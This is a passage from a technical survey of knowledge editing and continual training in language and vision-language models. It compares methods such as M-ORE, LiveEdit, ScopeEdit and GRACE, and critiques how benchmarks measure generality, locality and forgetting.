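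They propose relying on the model's own ability to combine facts. When they used recent chat models normally, without special prompts, the models often answered multi-hop questions correctly even after edits with older methods, and more capable models did better. Earlier tests had usually given the model an unfinished sentence and scored only the next few tokens, so it could not work through the steps. A low portability score in such tests may therefore understate how well the edited model would answer a chat user. The model still has to retrieve the edited fact first, which in a vision-language model also means recognising the person in the photograph.

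*Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation? (2026)* tested models that produce images as well as text. Edits that changed the models' text answers often did not change the images the models generated. Having the model state the fact before drawing narrowed the gap but did not close it, because the model also has to override what it usually draws. Changes to relations were easier to install in text than changes to attributes such as colour or material, but once the model recalled a new attribute, it was often clear what the picture should show.

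### What an edit request leaves open

All these tests depend on someone knowing the right answers after the edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that an edit request often doesn't determine what those answers should be. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new.

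The classical theory, from 1985, requires the agent to stay logically consistent and, when it must give up beliefs, to drop those that explain least and carry the least information. It deals only with full belief, in which the agent either accepts a statement or doesn't. Hase and colleagues take as their standard Bayesian theories, which add degrees of belief. Under these theories, the right conclusion depends on what the agent believed before.

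One of their examples is the request to believe that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American or both Canadian. Let $a$ be the model's earlier probability that Obama is American and $c$ its earlier probability that Trudeau is. If the two are independent and no third country is possible, then

$$P(\text{both American}\mid\text{compatriots})=\frac{ac}{ac+(1-a)(1-c)}$$

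The result is 0.75 with the invented values $a=0.99$ and $c=0.03$, and 0.25 with $a=0.97$ and $c=0.01$. Both models were almost certain that Obama is American and Trudeau Canadian, but after the same edit they should reach opposite conclusions. A benchmark that accepts only one answer would score one of them as wrong even though both reasoned correctly.

Edit requests also lack context. An editor who adds the claim "The Space Needle is in London" doesn't say whether the tower has moved, whether the old records were wrong or who reported it, and the consequences depend on these details. Some edits, such as one stating that the moon is made of cheese, would contradict so many other facts that nobody can list all the consequences.

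Hase and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on sentences generated from Wikidata and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data, so that they could calculate what each probability should be after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from those values, and its answers to related questions became inconsistent. Using calculated values avoids disputes over the correct answers, but the data are much simpler than the data used to train commercial models.

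The argument applies most strongly to invented replacement facts, which many editing benchmarks use. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* gives a visual example. If an edit relabels pictures of a nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument, as "oboe", nobody can say what the model should now call a picture of a real oboe. The paper's benchmark avoids this problem by correcting only things the model fails to recognise, so the new answer is always true.

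Real changes usually come with a date, a source and many documented consequences, so they leave fewer questions open, but they still leave some. Marrow's transfer determines which capital she works in, but not who took over in Tokyo or whether her family moved with her. A fair test of consequences would ask about the capital but not the other two, unless the update answers them.

### Measuring what stayed the same

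Locality, the other half of an edit's score, also has problems. In January 2026, Liu, Xu and colleagues, several of whom worked on the negation test, examined how text-only studies measure it. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that many studies compare the edited model's answers with reference answers from a dataset, without checking what the model said before the edit.

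They sampled 2,000 such questions from ZsRE and found that unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with the reference answer on only about 33% of them. Even on those, it reproduced the exact reference wording just 0.5% of the time, because a model may write "MIT" where the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". On the questions where it disagreed with the reference, it still scored 37.6% under teacher forcing, because a model given "Massachusetts" can predict "Institute of Technology" even if it has no information about the person in the question.

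The formula for locality given earlier in this account compares the model's answers before and after the edit, so it avoids the mismatch with reference answers. It still records only whether the answer changed. Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's predictions for the first token after the question. If $S_k(q,\theta)$ is the set of the $k$ most likely tokens, their measure is the share of tokens that the two sets have in common:

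$$\frac{|S_k(q,\theta)\cap S_k(q,\theta^*)|}{k}$$

With $k=1$, this is the share of questions on which the most likely first token stayed the same. The table compares it with the older teacher-forced score after 2,000 edits to Llama-3 on ZsRE.

| Editor | Teacher-forced match with reference answers | Same most likely first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 100 |
| MEMIT | 43.3 | 46.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 45.3 | 32.6 |
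| AdaEdit | 48.0 | 13.8 |

All three editors appear to improve the model's unrelated knowledge by the older measure, and AdaEdit does best. But AdaEdit disturbs the model most by the new measure, and MEMIT disturbs it least. AlphaEdit falls between them, which fits the limits of its projection. The researchers also varied how strongly MEMIT protects other facts, by a factor of 10,000. On Multi-CounterFact, the older scores moved by less than three points, while the share of unchanged first tokens fell from 95.4% at the strongest setting to 74.1% at the weakest.

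The new measure has the opposite weakness, because it can count harmless changes as damage. A model that used to begin its answer with "The" and now begins with the name itself counts as changed, even if it gives the same fact. Editing on short answers could easily make a model more terse, which might also explain why the older scores rose. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single position can't represent a whole answer. The two kinds of score are more useful together, since the older kind can miss large shifts.

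### Repairs from 2026

Some newer editors were tested with the stricter scoring from the start. *EtCon (2025)* and *CrispEdit (2026)* adopt most of Yang and colleagues' procedure. *KLOD (2026)* keeps teacher forcing for its main results but adds a check with free generation on 500 facts after 3,000 edits. In that check, KLOD did better on reworded prompts than two rival editors, which scored 53.0% and 56.4%. The paper doesn't report locality in free generation.

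*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) reports the fullest results, for a text-only editor called GLIME. While teaching a model a new fact, GLIME also trains it on pairs of better and worse answers to unrelated prompts, which is meant to preserve the model's general writing. At each step, it trains the model again on a few earlier edits and removes the part of the update that would interfere with them. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after a long series of edits from MQuAKE. Except for the first row and the multiple-choice test, they are explicitly for free generation or accuracy on chained questions.

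| Test | AlphaEdit | GLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Edited question, teacher forcing | 91.2 | 93.7 |
| Edited question, free generation | 60.4 | 83.0 |
| Reworded question, free generation | 51.4 | 80.0 |
| Multiple choice between old and new answers | 43.4 | 63.3 |
| Multi-hop questions | 7.9 | 18.4 |
| Locality, free generation | 20.9 | 37.9 |

The two editors score almost equally under teacher forcing, but GLIME is clearly better when the model writes its own answers. Even with GLIME, the model gets four out of five multi-hop questions wrong, and most of its answers to unrelated questions change. Jung and colleagues did not test negation. Their multi-hop result is much less encouraging than Ye and colleagues' findings with recent chat models. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Jung and colleagues tested Llama-3.1, an older and fairly small model, after a long series of edits.

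Methods meant to carry an edit through to its consequences have brought smaller gains or needed extra information. Redundant Editing, a method from He and colleagues, replaces ROME's single edit with redundant ones. It raised accuracy on two-hop questions by at least 15.5 points, which they describe as a 96% increase, implying a rise from roughly 16% to 32%. Specificity and the naturalness of the text declined somewhat.

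*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization (2026)* introduces JNO, which adjusts related facts together with the edited one. On 200 MQuAKE cases, it beat the strongest earlier method by 9.4% in relative terms, and by 15.8% on four-hop questions. But a case counts as a success when the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would write neither. JNO also receives the other changed facts in the chain as input, so someone must work them out first.

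*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) instead changes the training material, embedding each new fact in a story that explains its setting. Replacing the stories with isolated facts clearly worsened results on three datasets, especially on questions that depended on the edit. This fits the complaint about missing context, because a story can include why something changed and what changed with it, although someone still has to write a story that gets those details right.

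For images, Wang and colleagues propose VICE, which stores edits outside the model and retrieves worked visual examples that draw attention to the relevant part of the picture. VICE made answers much less sensitive to the background in their bird test and performed strongly on three standard benchmarks. Because it doesn't change the model's weights, its success doesn't show that editing weights can make answers depend on the bird rather than the background.

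## Experiments with long sequences of edits

A model in use needs many updates over its life. In sequential editing, researchers apply edits one after another to the same model without restoring the original weights. Some editors that do well on single edits fail early in a sequence. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for Vision Language Models with Low-Rank Mixture-of-Experts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports results for LLaVA-1.5 edited with MEND on MMEdit's questions. Reliability was 91.2% after one edit, 3.6% after ten and close to zero after 1,000.

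### Later edits disturb earlier ones

After $t$ edits, an edited layer has the weights $W_t=W_0+\Delta W_1+\dots+\Delta W_t$. Let $k_i$ be the key that the question of edit $i$ produces. Straight after that edit the layer returned $W_ik_i$, and now it returns

$$W_tk_i=W_ik_i+\sum_{j=i+1}^{t}\Delta W_j\,k_i$$

Each later edit disturbs the output. Suppose 99 later edits each shift it by a small amount $\varepsilon$. If the shifts are in unrelated directions, the total shift is typically about $10\varepsilon$, because it grows with the square root of the number of edits. If they are all in the same direction, the total is $99\varepsilon$.

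Li and colleagues, who introduced the method M-ORE in a May 2026 paper on modality-decoupled editing, found signs of the second case. They made ten successive MEND edits to BLIP2-OPT's image captions and compared the updates in pairs. The early edits mostly changed different weights, but the later ones kept changing the same small set in much the same direction. Even edits far apart in the series overlapped.

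Ten edits with one editor is a small sample, although it covers the stretch in which MEND breaks down. The overlap between changed weights may also be a symptom of the breakdown rather than its cause. MEND's auxiliary network learned to compute updates for the original model, so its updates may get worse as the weights move away from that model. Two edits can also change the same weights without disturbing each other if their keys are perpendicular. The overlap between keys determines the damage, so the overlap between changed weights is only an indirect sign of damage.

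M-ORE also argues that large visual activations dominate pooled statistics and weaken the protection of text. The mismatch in activation size persists in newer models such as Qwen3-VL-8B, where the average output of the visual projection layer was 51.5, compared with 10.0 to 25.5 for typical feed-forward layers.

### Storing edits outside the original weights

One response is to leave the original weights unchanged and store the edits separately, as GRACE does in a cache at one layer. Each entry holds the hidden state that the edited question produced, a trained replacement for that state, and a radius. If a later input produces a state within the radius, GRACE substitutes the replacement. Otherwise, the model runs as before. Edits can't overwrite one another's entries, but a reworded question often produces a state outside the radius.

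WISE keeps a second copy of one feed-forward matrix and writes all edits to the copy. A router measures how much the two matrices' responses to an input differ and uses the copy when the difference is large. To limit interference between edits, WISE trains groups of them on different random subsets of the copy's weights and then merges the results.

Separate storage has not made either method reliable. Jung and colleagues tested both on the text-only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a long series of edits from MQuAKE. GRACE scored 31.0% on the edited questions under teacher forcing but 3.5% when the model wrote its own answers. WISE scored 47.9% and 19.3%, respectively. GRACE had higher locality in free generation, 71.4% against 12.1%, but its edits rarely took effect, so they had little chance to disturb other answers.

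LiveEdit, Chen and colleagues' method, was designed for images. For every edit, a trained network produces a small "expert", a pair of matrices $U_e$ and $V_e$ of rank 4, in a single forward pass. LiveEdit stores the expert with two descriptions of the edit, one of the relevant part of the picture and one of the wording. When a question arrives, it selects experts in two stages. Hard routing discards every expert whose picture is not similar enough to the current one, using a learned threshold. Soft routing then weights the remaining experts by the similarity $s_e$ between their wording and the question's, and adds their outputs to the hidden state $h$:

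$$\hat h=h+\sum_e w_e\,\mathrm{ReLU}(hU_e^\top)V_e,\qquad w_e=\sigma(s_e)\,\frac{\exp(s_e)}{\sum_{e'}\exp(s_{e'})}$$

The fraction divides the weight among the selected experts, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ reduces that weight when none fits well. If only one expert passes the first stage and its similarity is −3, the fraction is 1 but the sigmoid is 0.05, so the expert hardly affects the answer.

The full results in *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for Vision Language Models with Low-Rank Mixture-of-Experts* go up to 1,000 edits. The table gives the reliability, in percent, for LLaVA-1.5 after 1 edit and after 1,000. RECIPE retrieves a short learned prompt for each edit, and LEMoE trains a new expert for each batch of edits.

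| Editor | MMEdit questions, 1 edit | MMEdit questions, 1,000 edits | VLKEB, 1 edit | VLKEB, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, last language layer | 93.9 | 71.4 | 94.3 | 68.1 |
| MEND | 91.2 | 0.0 | 92.1 | 0.0 |
| SERAC | 89.3 | 85.6 | 89.8 | 60.9 |
| RECIPE | 91.4 | 87.0 | 92.7 | 62.0 |
| LEMoE | 93.6 | 30.8 | 94.9 | 68.0 |
| LiveEdit | 94.3 | 92.9 | 96.4 | 92.2 |

SERAC and RECIPE lose little on MMEdit but about 30 points on VLKEB. VLKEB's questions closely resemble one another, and SERAC's classifier uses only text, so the more edits SERAC stores, the more often it has to choose between similarly worded entries. LiveEdit also compares the pictures, which probably explains most of its advantage.

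LiveEdit's generality declined somewhat, though its reliability scores don't show it. On VLKEB, its score fell from 93.7% to 82.8% on new photographs and from 95.2% to 84.0% on reworded questions. It did worse on image captions, scoring 72.8% on the edited images and 57.1% on new versions of them after 1,000 caption edits.

Other systems retrieve the stored fact itself and leave the model to apply it. *CRANE* (2026) uses separate indexes for images and text, and searches the image index whenever the question includes a picture. The vectors of similar images, such as two actors' portraits or two city skylines, often lie close together, and the search returns the wrong edit. If no stored edit is similar enough, *CRANE* states this in the prompt and instructs the model to answer from its existing knowledge. CARML, another retrieval method, uses a measure of conflict between the modalities when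 it selects an edit.

MemEIC (Seong et al., 2025) combines an external memory with two adapters inside the model, one for visual edits and one for textual edits. It also tests whether a model can combine edits, unlike ordinary streams, which test each edit separately. For example, a visual edit might teach the model to recognise the invented diplomat Ilse Marrow, and a textual edit might change her post. A question that shows only her photograph and asks for her post requires both edits.

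### M-ORE's update

M-ORE writes every edit into the same small set of weights and tries to keep the edits from disturbing one another. It begins with an ordinary gradient step. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on the new answer and $\eta$ is the step size, plain fine-tuning would change the weights by $-\eta g_t$. M-ORE looks for an update close to that step that also has little effect on earlier inputs:

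$$\min_{\Delta W}\ \|\Delta W+\eta g_t\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Delta W\,C_{t-1}\,\Delta W^\top\big),\qquad C_{t-1}=\sum_{\text{earlier inputs}}kk^\top$$

The second term equals the sum of $\|\Delta Wk\|^2$ over the keys of earlier edits and of a few unrelated examples collected at each step. It is the total squared change to the layer's earlier outputs. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta W(I+C_{t-1})=-\eta g_t$, and therefore

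$$\Delta W_t=-\eta\,g_t\,(I+C_{t-1})^{-1}$$

This resembles the way MEMIT protects other facts. MEMIT computes its covariance from a large body of text before editing starts, while M-ORE builds up its covariance as the edits arrive.

In a large model, $C$ has too many entries to maintain and invert after every edit. M-ORE therefore restricts each update to the form $\Delta W=\Delta B\,A$. The matrix $A$ has $r$ perpendicular rows of length 1, chosen at random before the first edit and never changed. Only $B$ changes. With $G_t$ as the gradient for $B$, and $z_t=A\bar k_t$ as the average key of step $t$ in these $r$ coordinates, the update becomes

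$$\Delta B_t=-\eta\,G_tP_{t-1},\qquad P_{t-1}=\Big(I+\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}z_sz_s^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

The constant $\lambda$ limits the size of every step. Each edit adds only one product $z_tz_t^\top$ to the sum, so the Sherman–Morrison formula can compute the next inverse from the last one without inverting anything again:

$$P_t=P_{t-1}-\frac{P_{t-1}z_tz_t^\top P_{t-1}}{1+z_t^\top P_{t-1}z_t}$$

A case with two coordinates and $\lambda=1$ shows the effect. $P_0$ is half the identity matrix, so M-ORE initially halves the step in both directions. If the first edit has $z_1=(2,0)$, then $P_0z_1=(1,0)$ and $z_1^\top P_0z_1=2$, so the formula subtracts 1/3 from the first diagonal entry. The diagonal entries are now 1/6 and 1/2, so the next edit can move only a third as far in the first edit's direction as in the other. After a second edit with the same $z$, the entries are 1/10 and 1/2.

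M-ORE edits the visual projection layer and the last seven layers of the language model, keeping a separate $P$ for each module so that large visual activations in the projection layer can't distort the statistics of the language layers. Li and colleagues didn't test a version with pooled statistics, so their experiments don't show how much this separation contributes. They did test the fixed coordinates by letting $A$ change during editing. On captions in LLaVA-1.5, this lowered image locality after 100 edits from 89.7% to 44.4%, and reliability from 94.6% to 83.7%.

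*ROSE*, proposed in November (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses a stricter rule. It leaves the original matrix frozen and edits a copy. It stores one visual and one textual direction for each edit and removes them from the gradients of all later edits. It also changes only the weights in the copy that have already moved furthest from their original values. This is nearly the opposite of avoiding reused weights, and it makes sense only if perpendicular keys are what prevent edits from interfering with each other. However, ROSE selects the weights after making the gradient perpendicular, which can bring back some of the overlap. A gate compares each new input with all stored edits and uses the copy only when the input is close to one of them. Song and colleagues report stable results over 1,000 edits and describe ROSE as competitive with the best existing methods.

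### Scores after 100 edits

Li and colleagues compared M-ORE with seven other editors on MMEdit. The table gives reliability followed by image locality, in percent, for the question-answering edits.

| Editor | BLIP2-OPT, 1 edit | BLIP2-OPT, 100 edits | LLaVA-1.5, 1 edit | LLaVA-1.5, 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, last language layer | 100 / 100 | 26.0 / 53.1 | 95.7 / 90.0 | 74.6 / 65.7 |
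| MEND | 100 / 33.3 | 1.0 / 77.2 | 95.5 / 59.7 | 1.1 / 61.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 60.0 / 73.3 | 36.8 / 70.0 | 72.6 / 96.7 | 71.3 / 77.7 |
| SERAC | 100 / 80.0 | 88.0 / 37.6 | 90.0 / 23.3 | 87.7 / 20.8 |
| IKE | 100 / 13.3 | 83.5 / 6.4 | 50.0 / 15.0 | 38.9 / 11.2 |
| LiveEdit | 92.7 / 95.6 | 91.8 / 92.8 | 93.4 / 100 | 90.2 / 95.3 |
| M-ORE | 100 / 100 | 96.1 / 88.9 | 100 / 100 | 97.4 / 91.9 |

M-ORE has the highest reliability after 100 edits on both models, but LiveEdit better preserves answers about unrelated images. When Li and colleagues average their five measures, M-ORE leads by 0.5 points on BLIP2-OPT and 1.8 on LLaVA-1.5. Its lead is larger for captions in LLaVA-1.5, at 7.1 points.

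AlphaEdit often fails on the first edit in LLaVA-1.5. It loses only about one point of reliability between 1 and 100 edits, so the length of the series isn't the problem. Li and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit can't reliably locate facts in a multimodal model. The choice of layers may also matter, because they applied AlphaEdit to the last seven layers, while Jung and colleagues edited layers 4 to 8 in their text-only models.

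These scores need care, partly because the paper doesn't state whether it used free generation or teacher forcing. The scores look like partial credit for matching tokens, which is typical of teacher forcing. After one caption edit in LLaVA-1.5, M-ORE scored 94.12% on a new version of the image and AlphaEdit scored 52.94%. These equal 16/17 and 9/17, which look like shares of matching tokens in a single 17-token caption. If so, some of the one-edit scores come from a single example. If the paper did use teacher forcing, the high scores after 100 edits are upper limits on how well the models would do in free generation.

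The timing of the test also matters. M-ORE's appendix defines reliability by testing each edit immediately after it is made, and locality by comparing the model with its state one edit earlier, so neither measures forgetting. A method could lose the first 99 facts by the time it learns the hundredth and still score 100% on reliability. Locality would be 96% if each edit shifted the next-token predictions by a KL divergence of 0.04, but a hundred such shifts could cancel out or add up to a very different model.

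Chen and colleagues use stricter definitions for LiveEdit. They test all the edits made so far on the latest model, and they compare its answers to unrelated questions with those of the original model. The difference shows in the results for MEND after 100 edits to LLaVA-1.5. Both papers report reliability of about 1% or 2%, but text locality is 75.3% in the M-ORE paper and 0.2% in the LiveEdit paper. This pattern would appear if earlier edits had ruined the model and its answers to unrelated questions then stayed much the same from one edit to the next.

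There is better evidence that M-ORE avoids such a collapse. Li and colleagues tested the edited LLaVA-1.5 on MME, a benchmark of general visual skills. After 100 MEND edits, the model's accuracy at saying whether an object was present and at counting objects fell almost to zero. With M-ORE, its general skills stayed close to those of the unedited model. The damage that remained was mostly to answers that were already uncertain. When an answer about an unrelated image changed, the original model's top two candidates for the next token had been much closer together than when the answer stayed the same. The image was also more similar to the edited one, with an average similarity of 0.32, compared with 0.06 for unchanged answers.

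### Edits that spread too little or too far

An edit can survive a long series and still have the wrong scope. In July 2026, most of the same team looked at this in Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing*. They took M-ORE edits to LLaVA-1.5 that gave the right answer to their own question and sorted them by what else had changed:

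| Outcome | Share of successful edits |
|---|---|
| Spread properly | 62.2% |
| Spread too little | 28.6% |
| Leaked to unrelated inputs | 7.2% |
| Spread too little and leaked | 2.0% |

An edit counted as spreading properly if it scored at least 80% on both reworded questions and changed images, and at least 95% on both kinds of locality, again measured against the model one edit earlier. Other thresholds would give other shares, but with these, more than a third of the edits that would count as successes on reliability alone had a fault in their scope, usually spreading too little.

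The paper's remedy, ScopeEdit, splits M-ORE's update into two branches with perpendicular coordinates, so that neither can write into the other's. The local branch is always active and learns the edit from its text. The shared branch uses image and text together and is meant to carry the edit to new pictures and wordings. A gate between 0 and 1 determines how strongly the shared branch learns:

$$\gamma=\sigma\big(\beta(\cos(z_{\text{text}},z_{\text{image}})-\tau)\big)\cdot\frac{\min(\|z_{\text{text}}\|,\|z_{\text{image}}\|)}{\max(\|z_{\text{text}}\|,\|z_{\text{image}}\|)}$$

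The first factor is large when the edit's question and picture point in similar directions, and the second is large when their signals are about equally strong. If the cosine equals the threshold $\tau$ and one signal is four times as strong as the other, the gate is $0.5\times0.25$, or 0.125. This gate acts only while the edit is being written, whereas DualEdit's gate checks every incoming question. Once ScopeEdit has changed the weights, the change applies to all inputs, so its gate can make an edit more or less cautious but can't detect unrelated questions later.

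On captions in LLaVA-1.5 after 100 edits, removing the gate raised image generality from 86.5% to 89.8% but lowered text locality from 98.2% to 95.0% and image locality from 91.6% to 89.8%. The gate therefore makes edits generalize less to related images, but somewhat reduces their effect on unrelated inputs. Having two branches matters more for generality, because a version with a single branch reached only 78.4% image generality.

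ScopeEdit had the best average score in all four of the paper's main comparisons after 100 edits. How much it improves on M-ORE is less certain, because the paper's new runs of M-ORE differ from the original ones. The table gives image generality after 100 edits, in percent.

| Model and task | M-ORE, original paper | M-ORE, ScopeEdit paper | ScopeEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-OPT, questions | 94.1 | 83.9 | 88.8 |
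| BLIP2-OPT, captions | 60.1 | 66.3 | 85.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, questions | 85.4 | 80.8 | 84.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | 78.7 | 78.3 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2-VL, captions | 80.2 | 73.0 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, captions | 80.5 | 65.4 | 73.8 |

ScopeEdit beats M-ORE in every row if both scores come from the newer paper. Compared with M-ORE's original scores, it is ahead only on captions in the two older models, where the improvement is large enough to be convincing. In the other four rows, the two runs of M-ORE differ by at least as much as ScopeEdit's claimed gain.

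On VLKEB, where the unrelated pictures resemble the edited ones, the two methods perform almost equally. After 100 edits to LLaVA-1.5, ScopeEdit reached 94.5% reliability and M-ORE 93.3%, and both changed nearly half of the answers about similar pictures. In BLIP2-OPT, ScopeEdit left only 10.5% of those answers unchanged, although its image locality on MMEdit's questions was 96.8%. MMEdit's easier locality test therefore does not detect most of the leakage in long series either. Portability in LLaVA-1.5 was about 61% for both methods, the same as after one edit, so the longer series did not make it harder to answer questions that depend on an edited fact.

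### Memory and time

Methods that store each edit separately need more memory with every edit. LiveEdit takes 0.32 seconds and 160 kilobytes per edit in LLaVA-1.5. A thousand edits take up 160 megabytes, which is small compared with the model's size of about 14 gigabytes, but 100,000 edits would take up 16 gigabytes, more than the model itself. The system also has to compare each question with all the stored edits or maintain an index to speed up the search. Before the first edit, LiveEdit needs about two days of training on one GPU.

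M-ORE's memory doesn't grow with the number of edits. With $r=512$, it stores roughly 56 million numbers for the seven language layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, or about 110 megabytes at two bytes each. By this estimate, LiveEdit uses less memory until it has stored about 700 edits. Both sets of published M-ORE scores stop at 100 edits.

The ScopeEdit paper timed several editors on LLaVA-1.5 with the same hardware. M-ORE took 0.89 seconds per edit, ScopeEdit 0.93, fine-tuning the last language layer 1.43, and AlphaEdit 88.3. AlphaEdit spends most of that time on its projection.

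M-ORE's memory use stays constant, but its fixed number of coordinates can hold only so many separate edits. Each edit marks one direction in an $r$-dimensional space as used. If the edits had independent directions, LLaVA-1.5 would have no unused directions left after 512 edits, and BLIP2-OPT, with $r=128$, would have none after 128. M-ORE would still work past that point because it only discourages reusing a direction, but each new edit would either disturb older ones more or be learned less well. Li and colleagues plotted the model's hidden states after 500 edits and found little drift on unrelated inputs, but the plots don't show whether the model retained the 500 edits.

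ROSE has a firmer limit because it removes used directions completely. Each edit can add two directions, so in a layer with 11,008 inputs, such as those in LLaVA-1.5-7B, about 5,500 edits could use up the whole space if none of their directions overlapped. ROSE skips directions that are already nearly covered, so its practical limit would depend on how similar the edits are.

### Streams of real changes

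The longest multimodal series described here have 1,000 edits, and most comparisons stop at 100. In text-only studies, Jung and colleagues tested up to about 5,000 edits and Lyu and colleagues up to 10,000. WikiBigEdit, a text-only benchmark from 2025 built from real changes to Wikidata, has more than 500,000 question-answer pairs. Most model owners would need only some of these changes, but a general assistant that answers questions about people, companies and places would need far more than a hundred.

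At 0.89 seconds each, 500,000 M-ORE edits would take about five days, while AlphaEdit would need nearly a year and a half at the rate measured on LLaVA-1.5. A harder problem than speed is that the protection of earlier edits can weaken as the series gets longer. Lyu and colleagues measured how much of the keys of earlier edits lay in the space that AlphaEdit treats as free for new ones. Over long series, this quantity became several orders of magnitude larger than in their own method, EvoEdit. In AlphaEdit, learning a new fact then conflicts with protecting the old edits. EvoEdit avoids this conflict but leaves less room for later edits, and it runs up to 3.5 times as fast.

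Real streams of edits also differ from those in these experiments because the same fact can change repeatedly, whereas MMEdit and VLKEB edit separate items. If Ilse Marrow moves to Brazil and two years later to Kenya, the second edit has to replace the first. M-ORE would protect the direction used for the Brazil edit and take a smaller step along it, although the Kenya edit needs a large one. LiveEdit would store two experts with nearly the same picture and the same wording, and its soft routing would give each about half the weight. A memory system can solve this by deleting the older entry, provided that it identifies the two edits as versions of one fact, but a method that blends its edits into shared weights has no separate entry to delete.

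## Experiments that continue training on the new material

Continued training uses a whole body of new material, such as a year of news stories with their photographs, whereas editing methods compute a change for particular facts. The trainer doesn't need to know where the model stores anything, and adding facts only makes the run longer. Researchers usually use supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to produce answers that somebody has written, and combine it with a way to limit forgetting.

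### Ways to limit forgetting

Replay mixes examples from earlier training into the new material, so that the model keeps training on what it has already learned. It requires access to the old data, which outside users of a model often lack. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) avoids the need for that data by having the model generate the replay examples itself, although replay then covers only what the model happens to generate.

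Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, dates from 2017 and penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2,\qquad F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p(y\mid x;\theta^*)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the set of original weights, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $F_i$, the Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the model's output on old data is to weight $i$. Suppose two weights start at 0, the new material gives each a loss of $\frac12(\theta_i-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1, and $\lambda=1$. A weight with $F_i=9$ moves only to 0.1, while one with $F_i=0.25$ moves to 0.8. EWC needs a sample of old data to estimate $F$ but none during training. It treats every weight separately, so it misses cases where changing several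 weights together does more damage than the sum of the damage from changing each alone.

Distillation from the earlier model constrains outputs instead of weights. In learning without forgetting (LwF), a frozen copy of the original model processes the new examples, and training penalises the updated model when its predictions differ from the copy's. This requires the original model but not its training data. However, it protects only the behaviour that the new examples bring out, so distillation on news stories about earthquakes does little to preserve the model's ability to read bar charts.

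LoRA keeps a matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, $W=W_0+BA$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA of rank 16 adjusts about 131,000. LoRA needs no old data. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study which found that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less.

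A mixture of experts adds separate parameters for the new material. MoELoRA, for example, trains several LoRA additions and a router that weights them for each input. This needs no old data either, but the router has to detect when an input calls for the original behaviour.

### Training on news and new entities

*When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* (Jiang, Du and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) introduces MMEVOKE, a benchmark that uses real facts to measure both learning and forgetting. It has 9,422 items in 159 subtypes, all from 2024 onwards. Just over half are CNN news stories, and the rest are entities newly added to Wikipedia. The model trains on a photograph, a general question about it and a summary of the facts. The test uses a different photograph and a specific question, such as which company makes the car in a picture of a Xiaomi SU7.

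MMEVOKE uses two models from 2023, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, so that nearly all the facts would be new to them. It therefore tests adding facts rather than replacing old ones, despite the word "evolving" in its title. Before training, LLaVA-1.5's output contained the right answer for 4.9% of the questions. Full fine-tuning raised this to 18.0% and LoRA to 15.2%. Qwen-VL-Chat started at 5.8% and reached 10.2% with full fine-tuning but only 7.0% with LoRA.

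Both models did much better when they could look up the facts. LLaVA-1.5 scored 40.7% with a retriever that searched by image and text together. Searching by text alone gave 37.3% for news but only 9.5% for entities, while searching by image alone gave 19.3% for news and 31.8% for entities. When given the relevant text directly, LLaVA-1.5 scored 56.1% and GPT-4.1 scored 75.0%. Some of the remaining errors may only be differences in wording, because the test requires the exact answer string. By F1, which measures overlapping words, LLaVA-1.5 scored 75.8% when given the same text.

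Training also damaged LLaVA-1.5's general abilities. Across 12 benchmarks, the average relative drop in scores was 25.9% after full fine-tuning and 25.7% after LoRA. LoRA learned slightly fewer facts than full fine-tuning and preserved general abilities almost no better. Instruction-following scores fell most, from 66.3 to 25.3 with full fine-tuning and to 29.7 with LoRA. Scores on science questions fell much less, from 69.8 to 67.1 and 66.2 respectively.

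Much of this damage may be a change in how the model answers. MMEVOKE's training summaries are about 40 times as long as its test answers, so training teaches the model to respond to a picture with a paragraph. When asked to say in one word whether a picture showed C++ code, the fully fine-tuned model wrote about the history of the "Hello, World!" program instead of answering "yes". Jiang and colleagues found that such failures lowered scores on every benchmark that expects a fixed answer format.

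*How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) reports a similar effect in models trained on one skill after another. Performance on a counting task fell sharply, then partly recovered when the model learned the next skill, without further training on counting. The paper attributes much of the apparent forgetting to a bias towards the answer format of the latest task.

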